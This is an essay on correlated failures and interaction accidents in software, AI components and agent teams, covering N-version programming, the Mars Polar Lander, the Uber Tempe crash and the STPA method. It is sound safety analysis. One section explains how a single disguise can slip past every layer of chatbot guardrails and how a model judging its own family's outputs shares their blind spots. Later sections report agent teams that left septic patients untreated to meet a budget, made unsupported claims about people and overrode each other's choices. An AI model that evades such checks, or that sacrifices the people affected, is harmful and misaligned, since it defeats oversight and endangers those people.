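*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had collected 20 versions from four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group ran 921,000 tests and also rejected independence.

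Students and small programs are a limited basis for conclusions about industry, as the critics said, but experience did not obviously help. One participant who had programmed professionally for more than ten years made errors that coincided with those of a student who had never worked as a programmer.

Knight and Leveson's data show that N-version programming made the software much more reliable. When three of their versions voted, the average group failed about 40 times in a million tests, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold.

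### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that work independently can produce programs that do not fail independently. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system receives gives

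P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance added to it is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the two teams worked separately.

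Two AI components that struggle with the same inputs can fail together far more often than independence would predict. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each fail on 90 per cent of the hardest 1 per cent of scenes and on 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each one's failure rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 1 scene in 10,000. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.8 per cent, which is about 80 times higher. When one detector misses a pedestrian, the other also does about four times in five.

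Adding more detectors of this kind hardly helps. With three, the majority is wrong in 0.97 per cent of scenes, and with five in 0.99 per cent, because adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely in scenes where most detectors fail. If any of the five can apply the brakes alone, the car still misses a pedestrian in 0.59 per cent of scenes, and it brakes falsely more often.

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later extended the analysis to programs that teams develop by different methods. In their version, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the second detector uses lidar and its hardest 1 per cent of scenes are entirely different ones, perhaps spray from other vehicles instead of dark clothing at night. The two detectors then fail together in about 0.002 per cent of scenes, roughly a fifth of the rate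 expected if their failures were independent. Designers should therefore look for components that tend to fail on different inputs, and hiring a second team may not be enough to achieve this.

They would also have to show that they had succeeded. If two components each fail in one hour out of 30,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. By the 3/p rule, showing each component's own rate takes about 90,000 failure-free hours, but showing the joint rate directly takes about 2.7 billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it for granted.

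### Measurements on current AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 69 attempts used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. Over half of these 48 versions never failed in a million tests, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

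Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

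Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 in a million for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups would have been well under one in a million. Voting removed nearly all the errors that only one version made, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two versions in a group shared it. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single version failed on more than 10,000. Ron and colleagues consider N-version programming with coding agents a useful strategy, which seems fair for software that doesn't need a calculated failure rate.

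Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. When groups of three programs came from at least two models, voting achieved 44 per cent of the improvement it would have given if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all three, it achieved 27 per cent. Random variation between one model's answers therefore helps, but not much. Changing the prompt made little difference. The programs also shared more failures on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

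Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

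*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such overlaps into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. The nine models therefore counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

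The table compares majority votes with the best single model in Kohli's tests and the Colombian one.

| Task | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence inference, varied texts | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, photo captions | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

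A vote can score lower than the best model simply because the others are weaker, so these figures alone do not prove that the errors are correlated. Kohli therefore also calculated what the vote would have scored if the nine models had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently. On the varied texts, it would have scored about 94 per cent instead of 72.

Some of the overlap may come from the questions, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But human annotators' errors overlapped less, with scores between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure of independent votes. Forecasting shows a similar difference. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters'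 errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that both gave the true answer would both be marked wrong. Still, a carmaker can't assume that one excellent detector will catch what another from a different supplier misses.

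On 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Nobody could tell which one from the answers alone, but instead of taking a majority vote, a system can treat any disagreement as a reason to stop or ask a person. This suits a legal adviser better than a car approaching a lorry, which may not have time to do either.

### Where the shared errors come from

AI components can have both common-cause and common-mode failures. Safety engineers already look for common-cause failures, in which one underlying problem disables several components. McDermid and colleagues give flooding and loss of cooling as examples. They also describe common-mode failures, in which components fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design.

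Training data is an obvious cause. Two companies may train their detectors on the same public collections of street images, which contain few people in wheelchairs. They may also hire the same contractor to label the images, and if its staff do not mark people half hidden behind parked cars, both detectors will learn to ignore them.

Many developers adapt an existing base model, so two products can inherit the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture or developer shared more errors. A buyer may not know that two models are related, and could choose two near-copies while looking for diversity. In the same study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

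Different models can also fail together because they share a sensor, such as a camera blinded by glare, or because the scene is difficult, such as a person lying in the road under a dark blanket.

Carmakers can ask suppliers about training data and base models, but they should also run both detectors on the same difficult scenes and count how often both fail. A large overlap shows up in relatively few tests. In the example with the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, 10,000 representative scenes would produce about 81 joint failures instead of the one that independence predicts. Finding no joint failures is less conclusive, because 10,000 scenes without one show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300.

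### Layers of guardrails on general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models often rely on several layers of protection. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, then adds one filter that checks each request and another that checks each answer. If each layer lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the layers fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three.

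Now suppose that 1 per cent of these requests use a disguise, such as an unusual code, that gets past each layer 90 per cent of the time, while the others get past each layer 0.1 per cent of the time. Each layer still misses about 1 per cent of requests on average. But about 0.73 per cent of the requests (0.01 × 0.9³) get past all three layers, which is about 7,300 in a million instead of one.

Deliberate attacks make this worse. Pedestrians don't choose to cross in the scenes a detector finds hardest, but someone who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and 73 per cent of their requests will succeed. An average over past requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the layers will resist a determined attacker.

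McDermid and colleagues ask whether the idea of common-mode failure could help developers assess how strong their guardrails are. They also suggest that developers could count each guardrail activation as an incident and set an acceptable limit, since several guardrails would have to fail before anyone was harmed. This would work if the guardrails failed on different requests. With the disguise, most of the dangerous requests activate no guardrail, so the incident count would stay reassuringly low while the harmful answers went out.

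Using one language model to check another is risky for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The bias was greater for models from the same company or with the same architecture. A developer that builds its answer filter from its own chatbot should therefore expect both to miss some of the same harmful answers.

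Developers can find out how much each layer adds by testing every layer separately against the same attacks and recording which ones succeed. If the second filter stops 99 per cent of all attacks but only 10 per cent of those that got past the first, it adds little protection. A restriction that doesn't depend on interpreting the text, such as denying the chatbot access to a laboratory's ordering system, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the filters.

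### AI as a check on people

An AI component may be a better backup for a person than for another AI. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in response to a test of whether language models can recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers judged the models unsafe because none reached 70 per cent accuracy. Radpour objects that people also miss hazards, especially when they are tired or used to a risky routine, and that a model doesn't fail for these reasons. If a researcher finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI finds 70 per cent, together they miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). If the researcher is exhausted and finds only half, adding the AI reduces the share missed from 50 per cent to 15 per cent.

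The same argument supports automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car. A driver may miss a pedestrian while looking at a phone, but that distraction does not affect the car's camera. However, a person in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both to detect.

Radpour's calculation multiplies the two miss rates to get 6 per cent, which assumes the misses are independent. If they aren't, an AI that finds 70 per cent of hazards could find all of those the researcher misses or none of them, so the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. The lower end also requires the researcher to act on every warning. If the researcher ignores half of them, the 6 per cent rises to 13 per cent.

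As with the drug-dose adviser, people may also start to depend on the AI, which Radpour regards as the most dangerous situation. A researcher who stops looking and acts only on the AI's warnings misses 30 per cent of hazards, which is worse than working without it. If the researcher does this more than about 58 per cent of the time and checks properly the rest, the AI does more harm than good.

Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes, though people who get too many may start ignoring them. It does not apply when a false alarm makes a vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry.

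The paper cites some direct evidence for Radpour's view, a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Radpour wants future tests to measure how many hazards people and AI find together, how much their errors overlap and how often people act on the warnings.

A laboratory could do this by preparing 1,000 set-ups with known hazards. Some researchers would inspect them alone, others would use the AI, and the AI would also inspect them by itself. Suppose the AI found 70 per cent of all the hazards, and the researchers working alone missed 200. If the AI found 140 of those 200, its success rate on them would also be 70 per cent, as expected if their misses were independent. If it found only 60, both would have missed 140 hazards, so the joint miss rate could be no lower than 14 per cent.

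The hazards that the AI missed would be just as informative. If researchers working alone found 80 per cent of them and researchers working with the AI found only 60 per cent, the second group would have begun to rely on the AI. The laboratory should repeat the test after several months of normal use, since this reliance may grow.

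## How can an accident happen when every component works as specified?

Backups, whether people or machines, protect against components that fail, but do much less when every component works as specified. Suppose the driverless car and a lorry 10 metres behind it are both travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out. The car recognises the pedestrian, slows by 8 metres per second every second, as its designers intended, and stops in 12 metres, just short of the person. The lorry's automatic brakes respond after half a second and slow it by 5 metres per second every second, also as specified. The lorry needs 26 metres to stop but has only 22, so it hits the car at about 23 kilometres an hour and may push it into the pedestrian.

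This is an interaction accident, in which every component met its specification but their combination caused harm. It differs from a common-cause failure, such as glare that blinds two cameras at once, because no component fails. Duplicate components would not have helped, since a second detector would report the same pedestrian and a second set of brakes on the lorry would respond after the same half second. A gap of 15 metres would have prevented the collision, and 10 metres would have been plenty behind a car that slowed half as sharply. Because the right gap depends on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, nobody can work it out by studying the lorry alone.

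### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when each event quickly sets off the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow put nuclear plants among the systems with both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, people usually notice a mistake before it spreads.

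Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such systems worse, because each one adds new interactions, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

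Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe if its controllers, which include software, operators, managers and regulators, keep it within the right limits. Each controller needs accurate information about what it controls, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. An accident can happen while every part is working if that information is wrong or nobody is responsible for enforcing a limit.

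The two accounts disagree most about prevention. In Perrow's account, accidents begin with small failures, like the stuck valve, that combine unexpectedly, and some such combination will eventually occur in any complex and tightly coupled system. In Leveson's account, accidents can happen without any failure, and designers can prevent them by working out which limits matter and making sure something enforces them. Both accounts are hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and an investigator can find some inadequate control after almost any accident.

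### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA permanently lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause will never be certain. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had managed the mission, appointed a review board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the engines very probably shut down too early.

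Engine shutdown was both a must-work and a must-not-work function. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, but stopping them in the air would destroy it. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the first sensor to signal contact triggered the shutdown. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and required two consecutive contact readings from the same sensor, so it would ignore a very brief false signal.

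The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement made the sensors briefly signal a touchdown. Engineers knew about this behaviour. In tests that JPL describes, the false signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. The sensors were read every 10 milliseconds, so a signal shorter than that could never produce two touchdown readings in a row, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. A 16-millisecond signal would do so about six times in ten.

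Under the system requirements, the software could not use the sensor data until the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it had to start reading the sensors much earlier to avoid a sudden change in the computer's workload. It therefore stored a false "touchdown" signal when the legs unfolded, and nothing erased it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked the sensors for faults. The false signals had ended by then, so the sensors passed. The software could now use the stored touchdown signal and would have switched off the engines immediately. The lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. One extra line of code to reset the stored value before each new check would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the next lander's software.

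The line was probably missing because engineers left out the sentence about not using the data above 40 metres when they turned the system requirements into a software specification. The software acted on two consecutive readings from a sensor that had passed its check, as the rest of its specification required. The sensors behaved as sensors of that kind often do. Whether everything "worked as specified" therefore depends on which specification is meant, because the software met its own specification but not the system requirements.

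The project missed several chances to find the mistake. According to SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, which reproduces a separate inquiry, a design error left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired during the test of the whole lander. The test did not reveal the false signals, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed this failure as a possibility, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

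The engineers could fairly have called the touchdown software a critical single component, because a wrong output from it was enough to destroy the lander. But a higher assurance level would have helped only if it had led someone to compare the two sets of requirements. Running every existing line of code would not have revealed that one was missing. A vote among the sensors might not have saved the lander either, because in one later test on a similar craft, two of the three legs produced false signals that would have triggered the shutdown.

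### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's records.

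| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
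| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected the woman from about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 71 kilometres an hour and could have stopped comfortably in about 65 metres. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steadily crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected bicycles and vehicles to follow their lane. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

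When the software finally identified an emergency, it held back the brakes for a second. Uber had designed this delay because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. The lorry example shows that this worry was legitimate, but the car did not warn its operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

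The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. By a rough calculation, it was 22 metres from her when the delay began. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked as hard as the road surface allowed, the car would have hit her at about 23 kilometres an hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Leaving both systems on could therefore have created new hazards. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

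The operator was the last protection. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that her inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

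Tempe is therefore only partly an interaction accident. The operator did not do her job, and the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, although it reported no fault. But neither problem was enough by itself to cause the crash. An attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking could probably have prevented it or made it less severe.

The operator was a better candidate for the critical single component than the pedestrian detector, which most engineers would probably have named before the crash. Holding back the brakes and switching off Volvo's system both seemed more acceptable because she could intervene. Together, they made her the only protection in an emergency that required hard braking, although a person cannot be developed to ASIL D. The NTSB found that Uber could have used its cameras to supervise her, but the company could not show how often managers had checked the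 recordings.

### Waymo on California's freeways

The cause is less clear in a more recent case, in which Waymo reports no injuries or collisions. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

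In May, seven cars had similarly driven between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and returned to the freeways in July. According to the recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

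If a car drives between cones because its detector did not recognise the closure, "component failure" describes the problem well, and the makers need a better detector. The term fits less well if the car recognised the cones but still moved between them to avoid a fast vehicle in the next lane. The detector and the part that avoids other vehicles would both have worked, but the software would have ranked the two dangers wrongly for that situation, which a better detector would not fix.

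The problem's return after the update is equally consistent with Waymo having fixed only one of two causes and with a single inadequate repair. Waymo has not published the cause of the November incidents. The three cars also don't count as independent evidence, because if they ran the same software, one error could have sent all of them into the closure. That would be a common-cause failure across the fleet.

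The police incident fits Leveson's account better. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally acceptable, but when police cars hold back traffic, human drivers understand that they must stay behind. When officers tried to control the traffic, this car did not respond as they expected, and several of them had to block its path with their own vehicles.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. This requirement applies to the whole car, so it covers both a car that misses the cones and one that recognises them but drives through anyway. The DMV therefore did not have to decide which component was at fault.

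### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies increasingly run them in teams. Researchers can study interaction problems by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team, then comparing the results.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some runs used one agent, and others used nine, with a manager dividing the work among the other eight. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The experiment measured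 which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With three of the five models, the teams' programs missed far more sepsis patients than a single agent's did. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, or about 17 of the 28 patients, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. For the two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. Each arrangement typically had about 30 runs, so a few bad runs are unlikely to explain the large gaps.

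Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for them. This is good evidence for their explanation, though a statistical adjustment can't prove it.

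The results were less clear for a program that recommended news articles, where agents had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap on this task was the smallest, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose teams do well on one task will do well on another.

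Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and had permission to change anyone's code. A similar arrangement worked when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. All the experiments used Claude models.

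These teams are close to a laboratory version of an interaction accident. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that changes other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. But if every agent keeps to its own task, none of them checks the work as a whole.

### Agents that share a resource

In those teams, all the agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. In 77 scenarios, they compared a single agent that served everyone with teams whose members could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the four settings. The clinic figures are for scenarios in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

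| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, patients handled successfully | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the first setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

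At the clinic, every slot was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. For 80 per cent of the patients the Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so a lack of information was not usually the cause. The teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when the agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The single agent, without those instructions, had a success rate of 84.3 per cent.

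In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request. But in only 47 to 67 per cent of them had it received the message before acting. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun. As with the Mars lander, the sender and the receiver could each follow a reasonable procedure and still produce a bad result because of timing.

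Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of the team runs in this setting, and agents often overrode each other's choices. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. The single agent saw every request directly, so part of the gap between it and the teams reflects better information as well as better coordination.

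Shared information can also cause trouble. Suppose nine agents each choose between two services, one that can complete six jobs and one that can complete two. If each agent independently picks the larger service 72 per cent of the time, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine always make the same choice, still picking the larger service 72 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 4.9. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, giving the agents in a group either the same number or different ones. With two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but their groups' results differed markedly.

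An interaction accident can come from the same lack of diversity that defeats redundancy. For example, a fleet of identical driverless cars could all avoid a closed road by taking the same narrow street, blocking it for ambulances. No individual car's choice is a failure, but the harm has a common cause because the cars are identical.

### Are these just requirements errors?

An engineer could object that interaction accidents do not need their own category. The Mars lander's software lacked one line of code, Uber's software discarded positions it should have kept, and Boeing gave a 737 MAX function too low a severity grade. Each was a mistake about what an identifiable component had to do, so the remedy is better requirements for that component. Even the agent teams fit this description, because the manager assigned no one to check the whole program.

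The usual reply is that a requirement can be wrong only in relation to the rest of the system. Storing a touchdown signal would have been harmless if the sensors had never given false ones. Engineers could have filtered the signals electronically, started reading the sensors later or reset the stored value. Calling the loss a software error means choosing one of these repairs afterwards. Before the accident, checking the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Checking every combination of parts is also impractical, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs alone.

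The objection is still largely right about the Mars lander. Somebody could have found the missing sentence by comparing two short lists of requirements, or the false signals by repeating one test, so blaming complexity would excuse ordinary mistakes. The objection is weaker for Tempe, where any of several changes might have saved the woman. The missing requirement there concerned what the software, Volvo's brakes and the operator had to achieve together, and did not belong to any one of them.

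Better requirements are also harder to write when a component has learned its behaviour. The lander's engineers could have stated exactly when the software should ignore a leg sensor. But the driverless car's makers cannot list every way its detector might reclassify a person, so they cannot fully specify what the rest of the car must tolerate.

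## Can assurance still be assigned component by component?

A DAL or an ASIL sets how carefully engineers must develop a component, but carefully developed components can still be dangerous together. To address this, aviation engineers keep the component levels and also analyze the whole aircraft. Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control, starts with the whole system and works out what each part must do. Researchers at the University of York write separate but linked safety arguments for the component and the system.

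### Aviation adds analysis of the whole aircraft

After grading the failure conditions, engineers who follow ARP4761 check that the proposed design can meet its safety requirements, and later that the finished design does. They rely heavily on fault trees, which work down from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they start with the parts and work out how each could fail and what would follow.

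Engineers then use common-cause analysis to check whether parts that should be independent really are. They look for parts that sit close together, share a design error, or could be damaged by the same event, such as a burst tyre.

This approach keeps large projects manageable, because a supplier can work to an assigned level and an assessor can check the work. The safety record of airliners is good evidence that the combination works for them. But fault trees and FMEA are mainly ways to analyze failures, so both may miss an accident in which nothing fails. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Leveson and colleagues argue that ARP4761 is therefore of limited use for modern aircraft, where software makes faulty requirements and unplanned interactions harder to spot.

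### Leveson starts with constraints on the whole system

Leveson treats reliability and safety as different properties. Engineers often write a safety requirement as a failure rate, such as the maximum rate at which an aircraft's wheels may brake by mistake during take-off. Leveson's slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* replace such rates with constraints on behaviour, for example that the software must not command braking during a normal take-off. Software that reliably followed a specification that wrongly called for braking during a normal take-off would break this constraint every time.

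Leveson's method for finding constraints is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which work as follows for the driverless car.

In step 1, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the car gets too close to a person. Another is that it slows so sharply that the traffic behind cannot avoid it. A hazard must describe the state of the whole car, because naming a part, as in "detector failure", would narrow the search too early. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people".

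In step 2, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The braking software commands the brakes and receives data from the pedestrian detector and the wheel-speed sensors. A remote operator can tell a stopped car to move off, and managers set the operator's procedures. The diagram also records the information each controller needs, such as whether someone is in front of the car.

In step 3, they ask how each command could be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways, and the table applies them to the command to brake hard.

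| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the software does not brake |
| Given | The software brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Given at the wrong time | Braking starts when the pedestrian is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | The software releases the brakes while someone is still in front of the car |

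The first two rows match NASA's must-work and must-not-work functions. The other two add timing and duration, which are easy to overlook when listing functions.

In step 4, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why the car might not carry out a safe one. Suppose the car brakes for someone who trips and falls, and stops a metre away. The camera sits behind the windscreen, so the bonnet hides the road directly in front of the car. The detector correctly reports no person in the image. The software treats this as a clear road and releases the brakes as its specification requires, and the car drives over the person.

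An FMEA could easily miss this. It would have a row for a detector that overlooks a visible person and another for brakes that do not respond, but here the detector and the brakes both work. An experienced analyst might think of the scenario anyway, but nothing in the method would prompt them to.

After stopping for a person, the car must therefore keep its brakes on until a sensor covering the space in front of the bumper shows that it is empty. The camera cannot see a person there, so the car needs another sensor, and a more accurate detector would not help. The new requirement must also go through step 3. If the extra sensor breaks, the car could stay in a traffic lane indefinitely, so somebody must be able to check the space and move the car.

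Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aircraft. The system that stops the wheels from skidding can make the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero, and the automatic brakes may then treat the aircraft as already stopped.

### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. These are the developers' claims about their own method, and there is little independent evidence.

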